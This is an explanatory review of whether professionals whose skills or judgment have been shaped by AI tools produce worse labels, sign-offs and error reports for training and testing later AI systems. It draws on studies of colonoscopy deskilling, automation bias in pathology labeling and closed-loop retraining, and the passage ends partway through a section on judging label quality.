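# Deskilled professionals as labelers and validators of future AI systems

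## What is the worry, and where did it come from?

Companies that build AI for expert work need experts to tell them what the right answers are. For example, radiologists mark tumours on the scans used to train a detection model, and the same or other radiologists supply the answers used to score the finished model. Once the model is in use, doctors approve its findings or complain about them, and the company uses some of this feedback to build the next version. Each step depends on the professionals' skill. If years of working with AI weaken that skill, or make people too ready to agree with the AI, later systems may learn from worse answers and pass tests they should fail. Doctors, lawyers and computer scientists have written about parts of this problem since the late 2010s, mostly in relation to medicine.

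Suppose a radiologist has read chest scans for eight years with a program that circles suspicious spots. The program's maker is building a successor and hires her to record whether each of 2,000 stored scans shows a tumour. She works with the program switched off so that it can't sway her, but in those eight years she has had little practice at searching a scan without the circles. Say she now overlooks some small, faint tumours that she would have caught at the start. She records "no tumour" for those patients, and the successor learns to treat that kind of shadow as healthy tissue. If the maker then tests the successor on scans labeled by her or by colleagues with the same history, its failures to detect these tumours are scored as correct.

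### Labels, sign-offs and error reports

She produces labels. A label is the answer that goes with a case, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", and a model learns from it or is scored against it. In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, a law-review article by two lawyers and a computer scientist, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) write that medical labels usually come from a panel of practising physicians. Databases that linked an image to what later happened to the patient were uncommon at the time. They add that a model's maker typically keeps back some of the labeled cases, perhaps a tenth, to check how well the model is learning. The same physicians' judgement can therefore be used both to train the model and to test it.

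Labels also come from paperwork. A radiologist who agrees with the program's "no tumour" and signs the report has given a sign-off, a professional's recorded approval of an AI output. She does this to treat a patient, with no thought of training anything. But software can later extract the words "no tumour" from the archived report and pair them with the scan, and her agreement with the old program then counts as evidence that it was right. The practice is common enough that *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024), a widely used guide to reporting research, asks authors to describe any labels they extracted this way from imaging reports or health records.

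An error report is a notice from a user to a maker, employer or regulator that an AI system was wrong. Makers usually release a model in fixed form and an updated version later. Froomkin and colleagues expect the updates to improve as long as doctors keep reviewing the model's decisions and their input reaches the training data. In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers to describe any tools for monitoring performance where safe use depends on users doing the monitoring. (The head of the agency's device centre has since said that it plans a final version, MedTech Dive reported.) Such tools help only if somebody notices that something is wrong. A false alarm is often discovered quickly, because a surgeon operates and finds no tumour, but a missed tumour can go unnoticed for years.

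New labels can affect patients through updates to an existing product. As Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), a manufacturer may update a device the FDA has already cleared without filing a new application for each change, as long as the changes are covered by a plan the agency reviewed beforehand.

People often use two more terms, "ground truth" and "reference standard", interchangeably. Ground truth is the set of labels that makers treat as correct in training or testing, whether or not they are. A reference standard is the method that produces the ground truth in a test, such as a panel of experts, a biopsy or several years of follow-up. Tejani and colleagues want researchers to stop saying "ground truth" because it suggests certainty where the label may be uncertain. They trace the phrase to meteorology, where it meant what an observer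 saw on the ground rather than a reading taken from a distance. A biopsy fits that meaning better than a radiologist's label, which hardly qualifies because the radiologist is interpreting the same remote image as the machine.

Expert panels are still common, but their members are fallible and in short supply. In a recent example from outside imaging, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used physicians' answers on 50 cases as its ground truth, while acknowledging that clinicians make calculation errors and disagree about ambiguous cases.

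The CLAIM checklist has five items on the reference standard, covering the method and the reasons for choosing it, the number of annotators and their qualifications, their instructions, and how far they agreed with one another and with themselves. None of the five covers how long the annotators had worked with AI, although a general request to disclose "potential errors, biases, and limitations" could include this. A paper can therefore follow all five items without disclosing whether its three subspecialists have always read scans unaided or have not done so since their training.

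### Deskilling and automation bias

The hypothetical radiologist suffers from deskilling, which is the loss of a professional skill through lack of practice after a tool takes over the task. The loss becomes apparent when she works without the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a tool's output while it is in view, even when it is wrong, and it can affect professionals who have lost no skill. If the maker had left the program running while she labeled, she might have accepted a wrong "no tumour" that she was able to correct.

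Writers on the subject have from early on conflated the gradual loss of skill with the errors people make while using a misleading aid. In *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine*, a much-cited warning in *JAMA*, Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini (2017) argued that overreliance on automated aids could deskill physicians in the long term. Their evidence was two studies of people using misleading aids. In one, 30 trainee doctors read electrocardiograms, and their accuracy fell from 57% to 48% when the traces carried wrong computer diagnoses. In the other, which had 50 readers of mammograms, the more discriminating readers' sensitivity (the share of diseased cases a reader finds) dropped by 14% on difficult images that software had marked. Neither study measured the readers' skill after years of using such aids.

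The word "deskilling" is itself part of the confusion. Cabitza and colleagues defined it as a reduction in the skill a task requires, but workers can keep their skills, at least for a while, after their job comes to require less. An early essay on AI and patient safety from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, distinguished more carefully between following wrong computer advice, which clinicians plainly did, and deskilling, for which reviews of decision-support software had found only limited evidence.

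The distinction between automation bias and deskilling matters because the remedies differ. A maker who fears automation bias can hide the AI output until the labeler has committed to an answer. Hiding it doesn't help a labeler who has lost the skill, and may make her labels worse by removing her support. She needs practice, or the maker needs another labeler or a reference standard that does not depend on her judgment. The two conditions may also overlap. *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people may go on repeating an AI system's biased recommendations when they later do the task without it. Hiding the output would not correct that, even in someone whose underlying skill was intact.

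Trainees may never acquire a skill if an AI tool always handles the hard cases first. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025) call this "upskilling inhibition" in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*. It is not strictly deskilling, since the trainees had no skill to lose, and a before-and-after comparison of experienced doctors would never detect it. But it could matter more than deskilling for the supply of labelers in the long run. Monteith and colleagues predict in a single sentence, without data, that over time many clinical staff will have no experience of the skills that went into training the AI.

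### The argument of 2019

Froomkin and colleagues give the fullest early account of how deskilling could damage AI itself, and their argument starts in the law courts. They assume that some day, in some branch of diagnosis, a machine will do measurably better than human specialists, making fewer errors of one kind (false alarms or misses) and no more of the other. They also assume a back-office specialty such as radiology or pathology, where a treating doctor still sees the patient and the machine is an alternative only to the specialist whom that doctor would have consulted.

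American malpractice law holds doctors to the standard of a reasonably competent physician in their field, and that standard changes with technology. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand found the owner of a tugboat, the *T.J. Hooper*, negligent because it had put to sea without a working radio and missed the storm warnings. Tugboats did not generally carry radios, but Hand reasoned that a suitable set was inexpensive and that a whole trade may be slow to adopt a useful device. Courts were long more lenient with doctors, who could defend themselves by showing that colleagues in the same locality did the same. Specialists have largely lost that defence as medical training has become more uniform across the country. Diagnostic software also makes it harder for a small hospital to argue that it could not afford the technology, since it can send its images to a remote computer instead of buying an expensive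 machine.

Once the machine is better than a human reader, a hospital that relies on the human and misses a tumour could be sued, and so could a doctor who wrongly overrules the machine. But the authors expect a period in which doctor and machine together do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes. The law would favour using both until the machine alone does just as well.

Financial pressure has the same effect after a delay. At first a hospital pays for the software and for as many doctors as before, so its costs rise. To save money, hospitals and insurers then cut the number of doctors and give each remaining one more AI readings to review. The authors doubt that a doctor with that caseload would catch subtle errors, though she could still stop an absurd one, and she would be legally responsible for any she missed. Eventually the doctors rebel, the cost of insuring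 them reduces the savings, or the machine becomes so reliable that hospitals remove doctors from the process. The middle stage is the most troubling for anyone who wants to use sign-offs as labels, because doctors approve a great many readings with very little scrutiny of each.

Fewer posts then mean fewer trainees. Students and junior doctors choose other specialties, and hiring committees spend their money elsewhere. The profession's knowledge survives in a few remaining specialists and in databases, but people add little to it. The article's footnotes cite mixed early evidence on whether AI deters trainees. A survey at 17 Canadian medical schools found that fear of displacement by AI put many students off radiology, but in the United States, the 2017–2018 round of residency applications brought the highest percentage of applicants to diagnostic radiology since 2010.

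The last step in the argument is that the loss of human expertise also harms the AI. A model that reads today's scans well still needs new labels whenever conditions change. If someone invents a sharper scanner, a human who could find tumours on the old images will have little trouble with the new ones and may see more in them. But for the model, the authors write, the sharper image is "a completely new thing", and its makers must assemble a new set of labeled examples. Clinicians may also start looking for smaller tumours at an earlier stage, which the old examples did not include, or medicine may change its definition of the disease, which means someone has to regrade the old images. Each revised model also needs newly labeled cases to show that it is at least as good as its predecessor. Human diagnosticians have to do all of this work, but by then hospitals have stopped employing them.

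The amount of work this would take is open to dispute. The authors were writing about 2019 systems, and they acknowledge that there would be less work if future models could learn from fewer examples or if an old model could label data for a new one.

### Diagnosis alone, or diagnosis and treatment

Froomkin and colleagues describe two versions of the worry. In the first, AI takes over diagnosis while human doctors still choose the treatment. This leads to the shortage just described, in which new labels are needed but few people can supply them. Developers could try to infer the labels from what happened to patients after treatment. That wouldn't require expert readers, but it is laborious, and the outcomes that matter may take years to appear.

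In the second version, AI also chooses the treatment, and the outcomes stop being independent evidence. This is a closed loop, in which the data used to retrain or test a model come mostly from decisions the model itself shaped. If the system always recommends a certain drug for a certain cancer, there are no new data on how those patients would have fared with radiation. If a set of symptoms always leads to the same wrong diagnosis, the records contain no evidence for a better one. The authors concede that human medicine has a similar gap, since it is unethical to leave patients with deadly diseases untreated for comparison. But human clinicians disagree with and criticise one another's choices, so their records contain some variety.

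An older case shows that treatment decisions can make a model's predictions misleading even when doctors are fully in charge. As Cabitza and colleagues retell it, researchers used records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia to build models that predicted who would die. One model rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk, and in the records 5.4% of them died, compared with 11.3% of the others. The asthmatic patients did better because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their death rate. The researchers caught the error because they knew enough medicine to distrust the result, and because this model happened to have rules that a person could read.

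### An unpaid side effect

The article gives an economic explanation for why nobody would see the shortage coming and pay to prevent it. A radiologist who reads scans all day gets better at reading them, and that skill makes her labels valuable. The hospital pays her for the readings, and the supply of people able to produce good training data is a free by-product, which economists call a positive externality. When the machine takes over the readings, the by-product stops too, but the loss doesn't appear in anyone's budget.

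The natural reply is that AI makers need the data and will therefore start paying for the skill. Froomkin and colleagues do not rule this out, but they say several conditions would have to be met. Makers would need enough income to keep doctors on staff between one generation of equipment and the next. (The average MRI scanner in 2013 was 11.4 years old.) They would have to keep those doctors in practice, perhaps by having them read cases in parallel with the machine, even though patients would prefer the machine. Capable people would also have to choose this work instead of treating patients, and become as expert as today's labelers. Froomkin and colleagues would not stake public health on all of this happening. Their scepticism is reasonable for the world they describe, in which practising specialists have almost vanished, but while hospitals still employ specialists, a maker can buy some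 of their time.

They also claim less than some others who worry about AI training on its own output. They say that closed-loop retraining need not make a model worse, and they reject another writer's claim that "entropic forces" must eventually degrade an algorithm's accuracy. They question whether anyone could be confident that the model's diagnoses were still as good as when it was adopted. Even if the model got no worse, it might stop improving, or retraining might keep reinforcing its early choices when another option was better. The remedies they consider include a control group of patients, a tax-funded corps of expert radiologists and new liability rules.

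### Four links

The 2019 article is mainly about a shortage of experts, which would occur only after major changes in the courts and the job market. Professionals who keep their jobs could lose skill without any of those changes, and that would be harder to spot. An AI developer would notice if it couldn't find a radiologist to hire. It might not notice that a radiologist had lost skill after eight years of reading scans already circled for her, because she would have excellent credentials and deliver her 2,000 labels on time.

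For a long time, people discussed the idea with little evidence for it. When Natali and colleagues searched the medical literature for papers that dealt seriously with AI and deskilling, they found 22. Six reported interviews about people's attitudes and expectations, and the other sixteen were reviews, essays and opinion pieces. The papers also disagreed about whether over-reliance causes deskilling or results from it.

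The argument that a radiologist who is out of practice could lead to a worse AI system depends on four claims, and researchers can test each one without settling the others. The full harm occurs only if all four are true. For example, if the first claim has a 70% chance of being true, and each later claim has a 70% chance given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is about 24%.

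1. **Skill falls.** Professionals who work with AI become worse at the task without it. The direct test is to take the tool away and compare them with their earlier selves, or with similar people who never had it.
2. **Labels and checks get worse.** This does not follow automatically. A labeler may take more time than a busy clinic allows, and the sharper members of a panel may outvote her. Automation bias can also produce this link without the first, in people whose skill is intact.
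3. **Tests and reports fail to show it.** A biopsy would expose a model that had learned to miss faint tumours. A panel that misses the same tumours would not, and its members are unlikely to send in error reports about them.
4. **Later models inherit the errors.** Scattered slips may largely cancel out over many thousands of scans. Mistakes that many labelers make on the same kind of case will not, and a model can learn those as if they were medicine.

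## Have the professionals who label and check AI lost skill?

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

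*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI between late November and mid-December 2021. The program marks suspected polyps on the screen during the examination. Because the centres had joined a randomised trial, the program turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program arrived and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

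Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) changed little after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, and rates fell at all four centres. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies, so if the doctors were missing more growths, these were mostly the less dangerous ones.

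The study can't show what caused the drop because it had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same months. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. The patients also changed somewhat, and for more than a third of them the researchers didn't know why a doctor had ordered the examination. The two centres with the highest starting rates fell the most, which would be expected if those rates had been partly luck. The results from days with AI are also hard to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies on those days, which is higher than the 22.4% on days without AI but lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced, though the difference from the earlier rate could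 be chance. The AI may have been making up for part of a real loss of skill, or the workload or the patients may have lowered detection on every day, with or without AI.

Budzyń and colleagues favour the first reading. If they are right, doctors who work with AI on some days of a randomised trial and without it on others may perform below their normal standard when unaided. Trials of this kind that support these tools would then overstate how useful the tools are.

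Even if the AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The doctors did not lack practice, since they still performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), doubted that people with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. The researchers similarly suppose that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

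In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed "skill reallocation", in which doctors stop scanning every frame for polyps and attend to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Levartovsky and Kopylov, writing in the same issue, cited an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was running. They took this to mean that the doctors were waiting for the markings. Three members of the Polish study's team replied to the letters and called their work "hypothesis-generating". Whether doctors have formed a lazy habit or lost a skill matters to someone hiring labelers, because doctors may be able to drop a habit when asked to search carefully, but effort alone will not bring back a lost skill.

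### Later colonoscopy studies

A Norwegian trial co-authored by Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Polish study, found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or larger. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and once the analysis adjusted for differences between individual doctors, their rates in the first and last phases were about equal.

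Differences between the two studies may explain their different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the tool. Their trial also ignored polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to detecting polyps that small. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, which may mean that they paid it little attention and so never came to depend on it.

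The trial also does not rule out a decline among experienced doctors. Their odds ratio, comparing the last phase with the first, was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the bottom of that range, their rate would have fallen from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one.

A third group, Okumura and colleagues, followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies. They found no decline in performance when doctors worked without AI, and doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about the study, called the result reassuring but noted that developers of the AI system were among the researchers. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide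 a loss of skill.

Together, the three studies suggest that a lasting loss of skill is unlikely, at least over a few years and in this one task. But doctors could plausibly perform worse without AI during periods when they still regularly use it at work. This is a concern for labeling, because a radiologist who uses AI in the clinic on Monday and labels scans without it on Tuesday is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

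### Evidence from other fields

Reviewers have found few similar studies in other specialties. Heudel, Crochet, Filori and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, a scoping review of work published up to August 2025, call the evidence of deskilling "scarce" but consistent across specialties. The consistency is doubtful. Their summary wrongly describes the Polish before-and-after comparison as a randomised trial. Their examples from breast radiology and pathology come from experiments in which people followed wrong AI suggestions they were shown, which is evidence of automation bias rather than deskilling.

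Another of their examples doesn't involve AI. British laboratories that examined cervical smears switched to testing first for the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The number of slides for people to read fell by 80–85%, and the number of laboratories fell from 45 to 8. Nobody in this example measured the remaining readers' skill, but it shows how quickly a technical change can remove opportunities to practise.

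Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, appraised nine central studies of doctors and diagnostic AI. Only the Polish study tested how well doctors worked without AI after a period of using it. Sánchez grades its result as a "signal", a term for findings that rest on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers.

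Some doctors expect AI to improve skill. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, argue that deskilling is a legitimate concern only when a machine takes over a whole task, and that doctors who have to confirm or reject its suggestions keep learning. They cite radiology residents who made fewer errors in scoring lung disease when they used an AI tool. But the residents' scores with the tool don't measure what they could do without it.

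The clearest case of deskilling in the strict sense comes from accounting, though the software was not AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news report in *Nature*, describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team examined accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This fits Oettl and colleagues' argument, since the system had been doing those tasks for them. A radiologist whose scans come with areas circled by AI still reads every scan, so she may keep more of her skill than the accountants did.

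Lenharo also reports a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and consult instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The quiz measured how much people had learned from a new task and could not detect the loss of anything they already knew, although the headline on the *Scientific American* version of the article presents the result as early evidence that AI is ruining skills. The result is still relevant to the future supply of people who check AI, because the AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code.

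Surveys measure how worried professionals are about losing skill, so they can't show whether skill has fallen. Lenharo cites one in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses said they were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) surveyed specialists who treat lung disease with instruments passed into the airways about how they perceive the risk. An endoscopist cannot count the polyps she failed to see, so she could easily be worried without cause, or be getting worse without knowing it.

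### Novices who learned from AI

The strongest experimental evidence on the other side comes from beginners. *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered field experiments in which medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from real patients' CT scans. The first experiment varied whether the novices saw AI input while training, while practising on cases afterwards, or both. The AI gave a probability of cancer and six features to explain it.

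| AI in training | AI in practice | Accuracy in practice | Change in sensitivity compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | – |
| No | Yes | 75% | 9 points lower |
| Yes | No | 71% | 5 points lower |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 5 points higher |

The third group in the table matters most here because it trained with AI and then worked without it. Its members were right slightly more often than people who had never seen the AI, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also seem to have missed more cancers, although the five-point changes in sensitivity are only borderline significant. A company that hired these novices as labelers would get more accurate labels on average, but possibly more tumours marked as healthy tissue.

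The second experiment was a better test of what remains when the AI is gone. Everyone diagnosed 30 cases, and nobody had AI for the last 15. On those, people who had seen AI input for the first 15 scored ten percentage points higher in both accuracy and sensitivity than people who had never had it. Another group had no AI in practice, but in training had seen the AI's probabilities without the explanatory features. They reached 82%, about five points above the group that never had AI. He and colleagues remark that the novices seemed to learn from data labeled by an algorithm much as algorithms learn from data labeled by people.

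He and colleagues also looked at whether people made the same mistakes as one another. This matters because makers often use panels for labeling, and a panel corrects one member's mistake only if the others don't share it. If three readers are each right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For readers who are right 68% of the time, the majority is right about 76% of the time. The researchers drew random committees from their participants, with a third reader to break ties, and measured how far the committees' accuracy fell below what independent errors would give.

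The shortfall was about six points without AI, two points in the groups that had AI during practice, and seven in the group that had it only in training. On the unaided cases in the second experiment, committees of people who had practised with AI fell three points short, compared with six for those who never had it. So the participants' mistakes became more varied after they practised with AI. He and colleagues suggest that people who practise with AI refine their own rules for reading a scan, but they did not test this explanation.

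These experiments show that exposure to AI does not always leave people worse at working alone, and that the timing of the exposure makes a difference. They cannshow that experienced doctors keep their skills, because the participants were beginners with little skill to lose and took the unaided test straight after the cases with AI. The experiments also compared participants' errors with one another's rather than with the AI's. People who make different errors can still, as a group, tend to miss the cases that the AI misses, and that overlap would affect a model retrained on their labels.

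### Are labelers the people at risk?

All of this evidence concerns people who treat patients, write software, keep accounts or are learning to diagnose. Whether it applies to labelers depends partly on how they work. An endoscopist searches live video while withdrawing the camera from a patient, and does not get a second look at a fold of bowel that was missed. A labeler can enlarge a stored scan, return to it later and compare it with an earlier one. If the Polish doctors had become less attentive, a labeler whose only job is to find tumours might not have the same problem. But if a labeler could no longer recognise a faint tumour while looking straight at it, extra time would help less. The colonoscopy studies cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because they recorded what doctors found and not why they missed the rest.

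Many labels, however, come from routine clinical work, which is done under time pressure. When an endoscopist overlooks an adenoma, they record the bowel as clear. No biopsy corrects the mistake, because pathologists only examine tissue that someone has noticed and removed. If a company later uses such records to train or test a model, the drop in detection that Budzyń and colleagues measured, whatever its cause, carries over into the labels.

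It is also unclear whether the people who label are the ones who rely most on AI. A maker might hire senior specialists who trained long before AI arrived and, like the experienced Norwegians, benefit little from it, or it might hire trainees because they cost less. There is little evidence on how well trainees work alone after learning with AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026), which pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that less experienced doctors detected more adenomas with AI. It names their later unaided performance as the priority for future research.

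A doctor who accepts or dismisses an AI program's markings in daily practice necessarily works with the program. The colonoscopy findings are therefore more directly relevant to these doctors' sign-offs and error reports than to labels that someone outside the clinic is paid to make.

No published study appears to have measured labelers' skill over time. The closest evidence comes from clinicians such as the 19 in Poland, and nobody has reported whether any of them ever labeled an image for an AI company. A company could test whether its labelers are losing skill by having them reread the same scans every year without AI, using cases where a biopsy or later follow-up had established the answer.

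## What happens to labels when AI has influenced the people who make them?

An AI-exposed label comes from someone who saw an AI output for the case or has long worked with such outputs. The label may still be correct, since the AI may have been right. When it is wrong, the cause can be the AI's answer for that case, a habit the labeler picked up from the AI earlier, or a loss of skill.

Hiding the AI's output removes only the influence of seeing it. The radiologist with 2,000 scans to label may still dismiss a certain kind of shadow with her program switched off, because the program always dismissed it. Simply counting her errors would not distinguish this habit from lost skill, but comparing them with the program's errors can. A labeler who has picked up the program's habits repeats its mistakes, including its false alarms, while one who has lost skill misses whatever is hard to see, whether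 or not the program would have found it.

Researchers have mostly studied the on-screen influence, which is the easiest to test. They show people wrong answers and count how many people correct.

### When the AI's answer is on screen

Teams that need many labels often have a model propose them and pay people to correct them. Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues (2020), in *Are fast labeling methods reliable?*, tested this method on ten trained pathology experts. The experts sorted cells used to diagnose asthma in horses, graded cells that indicate bleeding in horses' lungs, and picked out dividing cells in skin tumours from dogs. They first worked unaided and then, after a two-week break, corrected labels they believed a computer had proposed. The proposals were really the datasets' reference labels, in which the researchers had planted errors.

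| Task | Seconds per image, alone / with proposals | Agreement with the reference (0 to 1), alone / with proposals | Deleted cells found, alone / with proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma cells | 106 / 15 | 0.73 / 0.84 | 84% / 78% |
| Lung bleeding | 51 / 45 | 0.47 / 0.59 | 28% / 10% |
| Dividing cells | 338 / 111 | 0.43 / 0.70 | 26–66% / 18–41% |

(The ranges for dividing cells run from the hardest to the easiest to spot.)

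The proposals saved a lot of time on two of the three tasks and brought the experts closer to the reference on all three. Some of that gain in agreement was built into the test, because anyone who accepted every proposal would have matched most of the reference. But with the proposals, the experts also overlooked cells they could find on their own. They did even worse with cells that the researchers had falsely marked as dividing. Working alone, the experts mistook 14–26% of these cells for dividing ones, depending on how convincing the cells looked. When the proposals had marked them, the experts left 71–84% of the false marks in place.

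Marzahl and colleagues then used the labels of dividing cells to train a classifier. Its accuracy averaged 84% with labels from one unaided expert and 90% with labels from one expert who had corrected proposals. Even with the pooled labels of up to nine unaided experts, its accuracy stayed below 90%. The planted errors did no visible damage, perhaps because the researchers had added false cells and removed true ones in equal numbers. A real program that consistently overlooks one kind of cell would not make such balanced errors.

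Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the scores from EduPanel, a program built on language models that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first rated twelve videos on ten such qualities without AI. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers warned the experts that the program could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some of its scores had been changed by at least two points.

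The analysis covered 26 planted errors, and the experts objected to them 44% of the time. They also objected to 10% of the program's correct scores. They caught large errors more often, objecting to 55% of those that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off. When the researchers had not altered the program's scores, seeing them reduced the experts' average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Dong and colleagues report gains in accuracy and agreement, but not in speed.

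The experts seldom changed their scores, whether or not they agreed with the program's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the researchers had planted an error and 17% where the program was right. Of the revisions they made where there was a planted error, 17% moved towards the false score. Most of the planted errors therefore didn't affect the experts' own ratings, even when the experts failed to object to them. An expert who did nothing in the EduPanel study kept her own earlier score, whereas one who did nothing in the microscopy study accepted the computer's label.

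Some errors are also much harder to see than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions, which the workers believed an AI had extracted from company reports. The workers caught 82% of garbled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of figures whose only error was breaking a definition in the instructions, although the rules were on every screen. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

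Beck and colleagues also made half of the workers supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures, as one would expect if they were saving themselves effort. Their overall accuracy was about the same as the others' (68% against 66%), because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Everybody in the experiment saw suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes people would have made without them. Today's models probably garble fewer numbers than the errors in this experiment imply, so a larger share of the mistakes left for people to find may be the kind that requires knowledge of the rules.

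### Partial influence and panels

When a label is a number, AI can shift it partway toward a wrong estimate without the labeler accepting that estimate outright. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. The AI improved their performance overall, but bad advice led experts to replace initially correct answers with wrong ones at a rate of about 7%.

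Psychologists measure the partial pull with a ratio called the weight of advice:

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, so Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model instead. In that model, the AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own initial estimate did. The AI had more influence when the experts were short of time and less on those with more professional experience.

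An expert who gives some weight to good AI advice will often produce a more accurate label. But if a whole panel uses the same advice, averaging their labels won't remove the AI's error. Suppose every member gives weight *w* to the same AI estimate. Each label's error is then (1 − *w*) times the member's own error plus *w* times the AI's error. If the members' own errors are independent, averaging over a larger panel shrinks their contribution, but the AI's contribution stays the same because it is in every label. With a weight of 0.5 and an AI estimate that is 20 points too high, the AI's error adds 10 points to the panel's average whether the panel has three members or thirty.

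Labelers influenced by AI will agree with one another more closely, which AI developers usually take as a sign of good labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) observed this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a study in which 410 online workers tagged quotations from community conversations with themes. In the main experiment, the conversations were about COVID vaccination, and a theme counted if at least three of five workers chose it. The overlap between the majority's tags and those of GPT-4, a language model, was 40% among workers who saw no suggestions and 81–87% among workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions first. When only tags chosen by all five workers were counted, the overlap with GPT-4 rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

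The suggestions also changed the content of the dataset. Unaided workers found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four quotations, and workers with suggestions found it in 19. Anyone studying why New Yorkers chose to be vaccinated would have drawn different conclusions from the two sets of labels. The workers with suggestions felt more confident but were no faster. They took 66–79 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 for the unaided group, though they spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Testing GPT-4 against the assisted labels instead of the unaided ones would also have raised its score from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1, with no change in the model.

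GPT-4 may have been right about some of these quotations. Tagging themes is partly a matter of interpretation, and Schroeder and colleagues had no independent standard for judging the tags. Their experiment shows that people's labels moved towards GPT-4's, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use those labels to check the model.

### Deciding whether a label got worse

Researchers who plant an error in an AI's output know the right answer. When the AI makes its own mistakes, someone has to decide which answers were wrong, and that person may have seen the AI's output too.

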